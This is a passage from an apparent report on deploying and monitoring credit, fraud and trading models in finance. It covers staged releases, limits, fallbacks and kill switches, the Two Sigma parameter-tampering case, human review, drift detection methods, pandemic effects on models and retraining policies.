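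A shadow run also can't show how people will respond to a model's decisions, because those decisions never reach them. In the earlier example of the town with $300,000 homes, the pricing model would have looked fine in a shadow run, because its estimates were right on average and the company would have made no offers for owners to accept. Similarly, fraudsters can't probe a model that isn't blocking any transactions, and a trading model's simulated orders don't move prices.

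### A small share of decisions

The firm should then let the new model decide a small random share of cases. It should assign each customer, rather than each application, to a model, because otherwise a refused applicant could keep reapplying until they were assigned to the more lenient model.

Suppose the lender makes 2,000 loans a day of $10,000 each, and a fault in the new model adds two percentage points of expected loss. That is an extra $200 per loan, or $400,000 a day at full release.

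| Share of loans the new model decides | Extra loss per day | Unseen for 10 days | Unseen for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,000 | $40,000 | $360,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| 25% | $100,000 | $1 million | $9 million |
| 100% | $400,000 | $4 million | $36 million |

A 5% share slows the losses but doesn't limit their total. A fault that nobody notices for a year costs $7.3 million. A safer plan is to fix the number of loans in advance, then go back to the old model until the results come in. With a limit of 9,000 loans, which a 5% share reaches in 90 days, the extra loss can't exceed $1.8 million however long the fault stays hidden.

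A limited release has to include enough loans to reveal a fault. If a default costs 60% of the loan, a fault that raises losses by two percentage points means about 3.3 more defaults per 100 loans, which would raise a default rate of 10% to 13.3%. Among 1,000 loans, the lender would eventually see about 133 defaults instead of 100, give or take nine or ten, which is a clear difference. But if only a fifth of defaults happen in the first six months, the lender would see about 27 instead of 20 in that time, which could easily be chance. With 9,000 loans, the six-month figure would be 240 instead of 180, give or take about 13.

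Limiting a new model to a 5% share also costs money if the model is good. If it would cut losses by 0.1 percentage points, keeping it at 5% for 90 days forgoes $1.71 million. Fully releasing a faulty model would cost $34.2 million more than giving it a 5% share. On these numbers, if the lender would find the fault after 90 days either way, the 5% share has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of such a fault is above about 5%. A lender replacing a model with a nearly identical one might reasonably go faster.

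Releasing a model on a small share of loans or trades misses rare cases. If a segment makes up 0.5% of loans, a release covering 9,000 loans would include about 45 from that segment, far too few to establish a low failure rate. A small release also misses effects that depend on scale. A trading strategy may earn 0.10% on a $100,000 order but lose money on a $10 million one, because the larger order pushes the price up by 0.15% before the firm has finished buying. Each increase in the share is therefore a new test, and the firm needs to check the results before increasing it again.

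### Limits on size and speed

Some faults cause damage too quickly for a small share to help. A firm can also cap the number of loans the model makes per day, the size of an order, or the total position in one stock. These limits, which Knight Capital's router lacked, should run in separate software so that a fault in the model or its code can't switch them off.

If our lender caps approvals at 2,400 a day and a fault makes the model approve all 4,000 applicants, the cap limits that day's loans to $24 million instead of $40 million. But the fault that added two points of loss would never trigger the cap, because the lender would still make 2,000 loans a day. Separate caps for each segment catch more faults. If approvals for new businesses suddenly jump from 40 a day to 160, the total rises by only 6%, well inside the overall limit.

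An automatic limit helps because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, warns that an agent may take a bad action and then a thousand more in 20 seconds. At that rate, the agent would take 15,000 actions while a staff member spent five minutes reading an alert. A limit of ten actions a minute would hold it to 50 in that time.

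The cap is hard to set. If it is close to normal volume, it will stop a healthy model on a busy day, and after a few such days staff will be tempted to raise it until it no longer protects anything. A much higher cap catches only extreme failures. One compromise is a lower threshold that alerts staff and a higher one that stops the model.

### A fallback, and practice in switching to it

When a bank stops using a model, it needs another way to make the model's decisions. If it switches off its fraud model with no replacement, it must either let every payment through, including fraudulent ones, or block them all and leave customers unable to buy food. Meghji says that taking such a system offline without a fallback is itself an operational incident. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar concern. Some members of the group, which is drawn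 mostly from banks, technology companies and universities, asked whether using a kill switch to shut down a system could also impede payments across the financial system.

For a lender, the obvious fallback is the old model, provided that somebody keeps its inputs working. A bank might replace its fraud model with a few rules, such as holding large payments to new recipients. Both fallbacks will make worse decisions than a new model that works properly, so stopping the new model too readily does some harm. A fallback also doesn't protect against a fault it shares with the new model. If a lender had switched models during the Equifax episode, both would probably have used the same wrong credit scores.

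Plans for a model failure often rely on people to take over. If each of the 4,000 daily applications takes 20 minutes, the lender needs about 167 people working eight-hour days. With 20 underwriters it can handle only 480 applications a day, so it has to decide beforehand which ones they review and what happens to the other 3,520. Galletti and Goldman, of MIT, argue that bank boards should include AI failures in their business continuity plans for reasons like this.

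Meghji recommends trying lesser controls before switching a model off: slowing it down, then restricting what it may do, then sending its decisions to people. A lender worried about one type of loan could return that type to the old model and keep using the new one for the rest.

The firm should rehearse all this on the live system at a quiet hour. Someone with the authority to stop the model does so, and staff time how long the fallback takes to make its first correct decision. Rehearsals turn up mundane but serious problems, such as the only person with the password being on holiday, the old model expecting a field that no longer exists, or queued orders still going out. Corporate Compliance Insights says that the authority to stop a model has to exist before an incident.

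Stopping a model quickly matters more in some businesses than in others. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so stopping ten minutes sooner would have saved about $100 million. Our lender loses $400,000 a day from its fault, so if it lends only between nine and five, stopping ten minutes sooner saves only about $8,300. Noticing the fault a day earlier would save $400,000. Rehearsing the stop doesn't help the lender notice the fault, which is why Meghji thinks that knowing when to stop a model is harder than being able to stop it.

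### How many banks could stop a model

A widely reported survey seems to show that most banks couldn't stop a model. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 people at US banks, most of them in senior positions, in April 2026. When asked which part of incident response their bank was least prepared for, about 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% named kill-switch protocols. Crosman (2026) covered the results for American Banker in June, in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

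That headline misstates what the survey found. Respondents had to choose one of four areas, which also included compensation for customers and preparedness for attacks. They had to choose even if their bank had an excellent stop switch, and some whose bank had none may have chosen reporting instead. If everyone had answered at random, any two areas would together have received about 50% of the answers. The survey also counted people, not banks. Wolters Kluwer (2026) made the same mistake in its press release, which says that 34% of respondents reported having no kill-switch protocols.

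The company sells compliance software and services to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared, but 72% is well above half, and bankers do seem to regard these two areas as weak spots. Grant Thornton (2026), a consultancy with a similar interest, surveyed 950 business executives and found that banks were more likely than any other industry in its sample to describe their AI controls as untested. Neither figure measures how many banks can stop a model. Finding that out would require asking each bank when it last stopped one and how long it took.

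### Two Sigma and changes after approval

Trial runs and limits are of little use if somebody can quietly change the model afterwards. Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, uses models to forecast the prices of securities and trade them for clients. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against the firm, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, employees had pointed out by March 2019 that many of their colleagues could change the models' parameters, the stored numbers that help determine a model's output. Investment Executive reported that they could do so without review or approval. Two Sigma did not fix the weakness until August 2023.

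In the meantime, one employee, Jian Wu, made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models that Wu had created or helped to create. The SEC later sued Wu. Its complaint, described in FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025), alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 in an attempt to collect millions of dollars in pay.

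The changes led Two Sigma to make trades it would not otherwise have made. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they would have, and others about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million to the clients who had lost out and agreed to pay a $90 million penalty.

An alarm on the firm's total profit would not have gone off, because the gains were larger than the losses. Even an alarm on each fund could have missed the problem, since a fund that earns 6% when it should have earned 8% has still made money. Firms tend to investigate losses but not profits, even though an unexplained profit is also evidence that a model isn't doing what the firm approved.

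A much simpler check would have worked. When a firm approves a model, it can compute a fingerprint of the parameter file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. Comparing the live file's fingerprint with the approved one every morning takes seconds and would reveal an unapproved change within a day instead of after 21 months. Nobody has to judge whether the model works well or wait for outcomes. The people who build the models must not be able to control the check or alter live parameters.

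Even an approved change to a parameter makes a new model, which the firm should test and release in steps like any other. In the earlier lending formula, raising one weight from 0.03 to 0.05 turned Carol's refusal into an approval. Testing and releasing in steps slows down urgent repairs, so a firm can let two people approve an emergency change together, with a review the next day. The value of any approval still depends on the reviewer, who may need the model's author to explain what the change does.

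Fingerprints don't work for a model that runs on a supplier's computers. Members of the Bank of England's consortium noted that firms have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. A firm can run the same few hundred test cases through the model every day and investigate any change in the answers, but this misses updates that affect only cases outside the set.

The delay is the hardest part of the Two Sigma case to excuse. The firm had about 32 months between the employees' warning and the first alleged change, more than enough time to restrict who could edit a file.

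### Human review

Many firms also have people check a model's decisions (a "human in the loop"). Reviewers can spot an income with an extra zero or a payment that makes no sense for the customer, but they are much worse at noticing that a model is slightly wrong about everyone. Someone who checks 200 loans a day from the lender's faulty model would approve about 27 future defaulters instead of 20, and nothing in the files would distinguish the extra seven.

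Reviewers' time is also limited. Spending ten minutes on each of 2,000 loans a day takes about 42 full-time reviewers. If the lender employs ten, they have less than two and a half minutes per loan, and the quickest way to finish is to agree with the model.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 34% of respondents chose it as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, more than chose any other answer. The survey shows what bankers worry about, not how often reviewers miss errors. The worry is plausible, especially where managers reward speed, as Wolters Kluwer points out. People can also defer to a model too little. If the investors' allegations against Zillow are right, its purchasing managers overrode the model's offers and made the losses worse.

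In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publicly questioned the practice of having people check individual outputs of generative AI. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that they considered these checks inadequate and thought it more important to retain overall accountability, with firms making somebody responsible for the integrity of the whole process. The following month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further on AI agents, saying that relying on a person to check all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

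They are right that no one can read a thousand actions in 20 seconds. A named executive who answers for the whole process has a reason to pay for limits, monitoring and a working fallback, but can still be unaware that the model is failing.

Other regulators are pressing banks to keep people involved. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the EBA, said the agency had been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee AI's work, including repetitive back-office tasks. The FSB's June consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), still includes effective human oversight among 12 recommended practices and ties its form to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. Under that approach, banks could stop having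 people check every output but keep them involved where they help.

Human reviewers help most when they have information the model lacks. A loan officer can ask why an applicant changed jobs, and a bank clerk can phone a customer about a strange payment. Review also gives a wrongly refused person somebody to appeal to. A successful appeal is one of the few ways a lender finds out about a wrong refusal, since a refused applicant leaves no repayment record. Human review is therefore worth keeping for appeals, large sums, unusual inputs and cases near the cut-off. If that comes to 200 of the 4,000 daily applications, eight or nine people can spend 20 minutes on each.

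The lender should then check the reviewers. It can ask them to write down their own decision before they see the model's, which makes it harder to defer to the model. It can also slip in files with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, while making sure none of those files leads to a real loan. If reviewers catch 45 out of 60, their detection rate for errors of that kind is about 75%, give or take six points. If they catch 15, the lender should give them fewer files and more time, or stop counting the review as a safeguard.

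## Detecting failure before outcomes are known

A lender that makes 2,000 loans a day will make 730,000 before the first day's loans have a full year of results. Fraud results arrive sooner but are incomplete. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, in which the card system reverses a payment. If the customer never notices, the payment will stay recorded as genuine. Looking for the missed cases is expensive. If one approved payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, investigators who check 1,000 at random will find about one fraud.

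Firms therefore monitor the model's inputs and scores, which they can see immediately. Changes in these are only weakly related to a loss of accuracy, according to earlier research that Leest and colleagues cite. But waiting for errors delays detection. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), a study of Belgian card payments, noted that fraud researchers mostly diagnosed a shift only after the error rate had risen.

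### The population stability index

The standard way to watch a model's scores is the population stability index, or PSI. The firm divides scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band when it built the model (e, the expected share) with the share now (a, the actual share):

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
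| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Firms conventionally start to investigate at 0.1 and treat anything above 0.25 as a serious shift, so 0.063 would not prompt an investigation. But the change may still matter, because if the true default rates in the three bands are 4%, 10% and 24%, the average among applicants has risen from 9.8% to 11.8%. The model has correctly put more people in the high-risk band, so the rise is not a model error.

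Now suppose the lender's inputs and scores don't change, so the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but the default rate in every band doubles. Every term in the sum is zero, so the PSI is zero, even though the average default rate has risen from 9.8% to 19.6%. The lender should now expect to lose $4 on every $100 it lends to the medium-risk band, where it used to expect a profit of $3.

A better formula won't fix this. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. (The PSI is the sum of two such divergences, one in each direction.) The divergence splits exactly into two parts:

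total shift = shift in inputs + shift in outcomes given inputs

When the default rates double, the first part is zero and the second is about 0.049. The lender can't calculate the second part until it has the outcomes.

The customary alarm level also ignores sample size. With ten equal bands and only 100 new applicants, chance produces an average PSI of about 0.09, so a small lender would often get false alarms. With 4,000 applicants in three bands, chance produces about 0.0005, so a PSI of 0.063 certainly reflects a real change.

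### False alarms

Firms often monitor each input as well as the score. Suppose a lender tests 200 inputs every week at the 1% level, so each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The lender will get about two false alarms a week. If each takes an analyst half a day to rule out, that is about 52 working days a year, and analysts who keep finding nothing will start to check alarms less carefully.

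The lender could make each test 200 times stricter, which would cut false alarms to about one every two years. But the stricter test would catch a real change of three standard errors only about one time in seven, compared with about two-thirds of the time for the 1% test. Alternatively, the lender could wait for the same input to raise an alarm two weeks in a row. That would leave about one false alarm a year if the weeks are independent, but it would delay detection by at least a week.

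Neither remedy deals with changes that are real but harmless. With 28,000 applicants a week, a rise in the share who own their homes from 50% to 51.5% is five standard errors, so even the strict test will flag it, although it may hardly affect the loans. The lender can reduce this problem by testing only the inputs that most affect its decisions and by watching the approval rate directly.

### Using disagreement between models

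Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to build a monitor that responds only to harmful shifts. They started from the observation that plausible models tend to agree on familiar cases, where the training data leave little room for different answers, and to disagree more on cases where the model in use gets worse. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

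1. Train a neural network whose last layer has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. The firm uses the average prediction, and each random draw of weights gives a slightly different model.
2. Take a batch of familiar cases kept out of training, draw many models, and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the average prediction. Repeat this on many batches to find the normal range.
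3. Calculate the same figure for each batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, for example, 90% of the figures from step 2.

The monitor doesn't need outcomes, and once running, it doesn't need the training data either. The researchers tested it on three public datasets in which the shift makes models worse. They compared it with several other methods, including Detectron, an earlier method that keeps the training data and refits models during use.

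| Data | D3M, batches of 10 | D3M, batches of 20 | D3M, batches of 50 | Detectron, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

The figures are the share of harmful shifts each method detected. Detecting most of them from 50 cases is impressive, but the heart disease results varied so much between runs that the average fell when the batch size doubled. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small batches give noisy results and may cause alert fatigue.

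The researchers used hospital records to test whether D3M raises few alarms when a shift is harmless. A model trained on patients from before 2018 predicted deaths within 14 days almost as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other ages, its performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change, as did the other methods.

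None of the tests used financial data. The method also needs a neural network, or something similar, so a lender couldn't simply attach it to a gradient-boosted credit model. At the 10% level used in the table, weekly checks would produce about five false alarms a year. If the setting that controls how much the drawn models vary is badly chosen, the monitor can raise an alarm on every batch.

The researchers' guarantees depend on assumptions about how the inputs and the true answers change. Those assumptions fail when default rates double among otherwise identical applicants. The inputs are the same, so the drawn models disagree exactly as often as before and there is no alarm. They can also agree on a wrong answer, as they might in the earlier example of a loan type sold only during a boom.

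### Changed customers or broken data

Suppose the PSI reaches 0.063 because a tenth of applicants have moved from the low-risk band to the high-risk one. Riskier people may be applying, in which case the average default rate among applicants is 11.8% and the model is working. Or a data transfer may have failed, so that some good applicants' incomes are arriving as zero. The average default rate is then still 9.8%, and the lender is wrongly refusing a tenth of its applicants.

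Importance weighting is a common way to estimate current performance. It weights old cases with known outcomes so that their mix of inputs matches that of the new cases. Here the lender would count each old low-risk loan 0.8 times and each old high-risk loan 1.5 times. This gives a default rate of 11.8%, which is correct if the applicants have changed but not if the data are faulty.

Leest and colleagues measured the size of this mistake with a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. They estimated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases caught. When users' behaviour changed, the importance-weighting estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When a failed data transfer wrongly set many users' activity to zero, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed.

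They propose reproducing both kinds of change on old cases. If the firm's logs show that a fault has left 10% of incomes missing, for example, the firm deletes 10% of incomes from its records of old loans. It then weights those loans to match today's applicants, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect. Finally, it runs the model on the weighted loans and compares the predictions with the known outcomes. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would help.

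The researchers simulated six faults: a missing field, a failed link to another table, an out-of-date summary, a delay in processing recent events, a changed code or definition, and an update that changes several calculations together. One of their datasets contained LendingClub loans, and they used it to test the faults that didn't involve delays. The table gives the average error in the estimated AUC.

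| Method | Missing data | Changed definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 0.0280 | 0.0293 |
| Importance weighting | 0.0212 | 0.0206 |
| Reproduce only the faults | 0.0195 | 0.0179 |
| Reproduce the faults and the change in borrowers | 0.0115 | 0.0110 |

Reproducing both changes cut the error by about 60% compared with assuming that nothing had changed. However, assuming no change was slightly more accurate for the F1 score on loans with missing data.

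These results are for simulated faults the researchers had already identified, and real faults may be harder to recognise. In a test with four faults at once, the estimates got worse as the share of identified faults fell, though an incomplete list was still useful. The method also assumes that old loans cover the kinds of applicant the lender sees now, and that applicants who match on the unaffected inputs still behave as they used to. In a 12-week trial on the subscription data, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The researchers don't know why the rate rose, but the faults they had introduced didn't cause the fall in performance.

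The same trial shows that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a changed payment code was doing more damage than a faulty link to users' profiles. The link was failing for a substantial share of cases, but repairing it would have gained little.

Some faults begin outside the firm's systems. When a code change at Equifax gave lenders wrong credit scores, the lenders' logs would not have recorded the change. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that another model can also cause a shift. Suppose a payment model catches 800 of 1,000 frauds and wrongly flags 2,000 genuine payments, so 29% of its alerts are correct. If a better model at login then stops half the fraudsters, the payment model may catch 400 of the remaining 500 frauds and still wrongly flag 2,000 genuine payments. Only 17% of its alerts will then be correct, although it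 is working as well as before.

### Learning from the first outcomes

Before loans mature, a lender can count how many borrowers miss one of their first payments and compare the figure with that for earlier loans at the same age. A difference is usually the earliest direct evidence that the relation between the model's inputs and outcomes has changed.

However, totals can hide such a change. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have debt ratios 10 points above average and a predicted default rate of 14%, while another 1,000 have ratios 10 points below average and a predicted rate of 8%. The actual rates are 18% and 4%. The lender expected 220 defaults and got 220, so its overall error rate hasn't changed, although the model now badly underestimates the importance of debt.

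Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, propose a more sensitive check. For a logistic regression, it multiplies each borrower's error (1 for a default or 0 for repayment, minus the predicted probability) by each input. These products average zero over the training data. In the example, the average for the debt ratio is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.07, which is clear evidence of a change. The check also shows which weight is wrong. The researchers set the alarm level using data from a stable period that they kept out of training, which lets a firm choose its false-alarm rate.

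A bank may also be able to estimate defaults from other records, such as card transactions, which it sees every day. Official economic figures can arrive a couple of months late. *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics* (Begicheva and Zaytsev, 2021) used card transactions at a large Russian bank to predict the daily share of clients at least 90 days behind on payments. Its neural networks did better than a model using summary statistics. But the networks also learned from past data, so a new kind of crisis could make their predictions wrong too.

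### Credit models in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic tested these signals in 2020. That August, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks holding about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of them, about 35%, said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The survey distinguished only small effects from large ones and didn't measure how much money was at stake. August was also too early for many loans to have defaulted, so some banks may have had problems they couldn't yet see.

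Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, thought the likely causes were large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and paused mortgage payments. These forced banks to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones. Banks kept using machine learning, and half said it had become more important to them. Some used it to process applications for government-guaranteed loans. Under one such scheme, Bounce Back Loans, banks lent without assessing creditworthiness and later used models to find the riskier loans.

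In the United States, the usual warning signs were misleading. Unemployment reached 14.8%, but late payments on mortgages and car loans fell, the Federal Reserve (2021) reported in March 2021. They had risen sharply in the previous recession. One reason for the difference was forbearance, which lets borrowers pause their payments. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports that about 8% of borrowers were already behind on their mortgages when they entered forbearance, and that lenders afterwards reported the vast majority of borrowers as up to date.

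The Philadelphia Fed (2024) found that credit scores also rose, most of all for people who had started with low ones, and that the gap between high and low scores stayed narrower until the third quarter of 2023. A lender monitoring its inputs and early payments would have seen safer-looking applicants and fewer late payments. Some of the improvement was real, because government payments and lower spending helped people keep up with their debts. But late payments on credit cards began to rise at the end of 2021, according to *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise*. A score of 660 earned during the relief programmes may not have indicated the same credit risk as a 660 from 2019.

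Maia Polo and colleagues examined monthly records of a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020, each labeled by whether the person fell 30 days behind on payments in the next three months. Inputs had been shifting from the start. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the COVID-19 crisis, changes in outcomes made up a larger share of the total shift. The researchers suspect that longer payment periods and lower interest rates were responsible. A monitor that tracked only inputs would have missed this part of the shift, and the researchers could measure it only after the three months had passed.

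Some credit models held up reasonably well. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), mortgage models that accounted for the wider economy kept a small advantage of about 0.004 AUC on loans from 2020 and 2021. Default rates on those loans were 0.68% and 1.00%, close to the earlier level, so this was a much milder test than the 2008 crisis. Forbearance had also changed what the default label measured. Insurance Journal (2021) reported a claim that insurance risk scores, which use much of the same data as credit scores, had stayed stable and predictive, but the evidence came from TransUnion, which sells such scores.

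Updating a model quickly had mixed results. The Chinese credit-spread models described earlier did well with a rolling six-month window. But a model trained on crisis data can treat a temporary shock as a lasting change. In *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024), a one-year jump in recorded defaults in 2020 led every model to predict very high worst-case losses for 2021.

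### Fraud models in the pandemic

The sharpest decline in model performance covered here is in card fraud. In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) trained a gradient-boosting model on online payments from a major French bank. For each of two countries, they used three-quarters of the 2018 data for training and tested the model on the rest and on payments from 2020. They measured the share of frauds caught when the number of alerts equalled the number of frauds.

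| Test | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, AUC | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Country A, frauds caught | 21.5% | 0.7% |
| Country B, AUC | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Country B, frauds caught | 17.2% | 0.5% |

The inputs were a clear warning sign in this case, unlike in the case of the American credit scores. Samples of payments from different periods differed much more than samples from the same period, and the bank could have measured that without knowing which payments were fraudulent.

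The researchers also tried anomaly detectors, which learn only what genuine payments look like and flag anything unusual. In theory, these should cope better with new kinds of fraud. The most stable, ECOD, had an AUC of 0.62 in country A in both years, but it caught less than 1% of frauds in either year. Even after its decline, the old gradient-boosting model ranked payments better in 2020.

The pandemic changed how people shopped online, but it may not explain the whole fall. Fraudsters also change their methods over time, and two years had passed. The bank's data came from two datasets, one for 2018 and 2019 and one for 2020 and 2021, so some inputs may have been recorded differently. Testing the 2018 model on 2019 payments would help to separate these explanations, because those payments predate the pandemic and come from the same dataset as the training data.

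## Deciding when to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw a model

A firm that suspects a model is getting worse can leave it alone, recalibrate it, retrain it or withdraw it. Recalibrating adjusts the model's predicted probabilities but keeps its ranking of people. Retraining fits the model again on newer data, and withdrawing it means using the fallback instead. If the cause is faulty data, such as incomes arriving as zero, the firm should repair the data before changing the model.

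### What each choice can repair

| Choice | What it can repair | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Nothing, though harmless or brief changes need no repair | Losses continue if the change is real and lasting |
| Recalibrate | Prior-probability shift, and other errors that depend only on the score | The probabilities follow a change that was temporary or due to chance |
| Retrain | Concept shift, and covariate shift where the old model was extrapolating | Some decisions that were right become wrong |
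| Withdraw | Nothing, but it stops the model's errors | The fallback makes worse decisions than a healthy model |

The simplest recalibration changes one constant, which was enough to remove most of the calibration gap in the 2016 LendingClub loans. A more flexible method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the default rate of past borrowers who had similar scores. It also ensures that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose four equal-sized groups with predicted default rates of 5%, 8%, 12% and 16% default at 6%, 11%, 9% and 20%. The second group defaulted more often than the third despite its lower predicted rate, so the method merges the two and gives both 10%.

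Neither method can distinguish between borrowers who have the same score. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of default for each of 1,000 people with high debts and 1,000 people with short credit histories. Interest rates then rise, and 16% of the high-debt group default, compared with 4% of the other group. The average is still 10%, so recalibrating changes nothing. The lender keeps approving the high-debt group, expecting to earn $3 on every $100 lent, but loses $1.20 instead. Only retraining can enable the model to distinguish between the two groups.

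But retraining needs far more data. About 1,000 finished loans may be enough to estimate one constant, but not to refit hundreds of trees. The newest finished loans may also come from an unusual period, and they include only people whom the old model approved. A retrained model therefore needs its own tests and a limited release.

Withdrawal makes sense when the model is expected to do more harm on average than the fallback would. The faulty model at the lender described earlier cost an extra $400,000 a day. If the lender's fallback costs $100,000 a day more than a healthy model, it should switch once it puts the chance of a fault above 25%. It should withdraw the model for good if it can't find the cause, if no outcomes exist for the kind of customer it now serves, or if a simpler model does as well.

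### Four update policies on the same loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared update policies on 1.35 million LendingClub loans made between 2007 and 2018. They trained a gradient-boosting model on the loans from before 2010, then tested four policies on each year from 2010 to 2018:

- make no updates;
- recalibrate every year with isotonic regression, using the previous year's loans;
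- retrain every year on the previous three years' loans;
- update only when a rule calls for it.

The rule starts from a drift score, which compares each year's borrowers with those of recent years. For each numeric input, the score uses the largest gap between the shares of earlier and new borrowers who fall below the same value. If 40% of earlier borrowers and 45% of new ones earned less than $50,000, and the gap is no wider at any other income, the figure is 0.05. For each categorical input, such as the borrower's state, the score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares in each category match and grows as they differ more. The drift score is the average of the mean figure for numeric inputs and the mean figure for categorical ones.

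The rule makes no change if the score is low (below about 0.03). If the score is moderate (about 0.03 to 0.05), the rule recalibrates the model only if the calibration gap has passed a set limit. If the score is above about 0.05, the rule always retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if the calibration gap is too large or the AUC is too low.

The researchers also measured how steady each policy kept the model. With A for the AUC and C for the calibration gap in each of the nine years, volatility is

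V = (1/8) Σ (|Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁| + |Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁|)

If the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.64 and the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.03, the two changes together add 0.03 to the sum. Downside volatility counts only the years when the model got worse. The cost measure counts retraining as 5 units and recalibrating as 1.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration gap | Volatility | Downside volatility | Reported cost |
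|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 0.024 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 0.014 | 45 |
| Update by rule | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 0.017 | 12 |

The model retrained every year ranked borrowers best and had the smallest average calibration gap. Following the rule meant retraining once and recalibrating twice in nine years, and it still produced about 62% of the improvement in AUC.

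That improvement is probably large partly because the model used for comparison was weak. That model never changed and was trained only on loans made between June 2007 and the end of 2009, when LendingClub was new and the United States was in a financial crisis. Shoeibi and colleagues, using other inputs from the same lender, found a gain of at most 0.016, compared with 0.053 here.

Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average, but it made the model's reliability less steady than leaving the model alone. Rahman and Tabassum suspect that the flexible method overfits noise in a single year's loans. The delay from using last year's data could have the same effect, and seems the more likely cause in years with hundreds of thousands of loans. If default rates alternate between 10% and 14%, a model that always predicts 12% is wrong by two percentage points every year, while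 one that predicts last year's rate is wrong by four. If rates instead climb from 10% to 12%, 14% and 16%, the recalibrated model is always two points too low, while a model that still predicts 10% ends up six points too low.

Steadiness is a doubtful goal because the volatility measure penalises improvements as much as declines. A useless model with an AUC of 0.5 every year would score well on it. The rule had the lowest overall volatility, but yearly retraining had the lowest downside volatility, which matters more to a lender. A version of the rule with one recalibration instead of two had a calibration gap of 2.6 points, but the researchers preferred the version with a gap of 3.2 points because it was steadier.

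They also chose the rule's thresholds using the same nine years on which they scored it. Their search produced 23 different sequences of updates, and picking the best of 23 overstates how well the rule performs, as it does in a backtest. A fair test would choose the thresholds using the early years and score the rule on the later ones.

The differences in volatility are also uncertain. The 95% intervals run from 0.026 to 0.069 for the rule and from 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining, and those for yearly recalibration and no updates overlap too. The researchers calculated the intervals by drawing years at random, which can put 2010 next to 2017 and make the jumps between years larger. That may be why the measured volatility with no updates, 0.032, lies just outside its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078.

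The costs are also inconsistent. One retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7 units, not 12. The extra 5 may be for the model's first training, but the policy with no updates also needed that training and has a cost of zero. The rule costs much less than yearly retraining on either figure.

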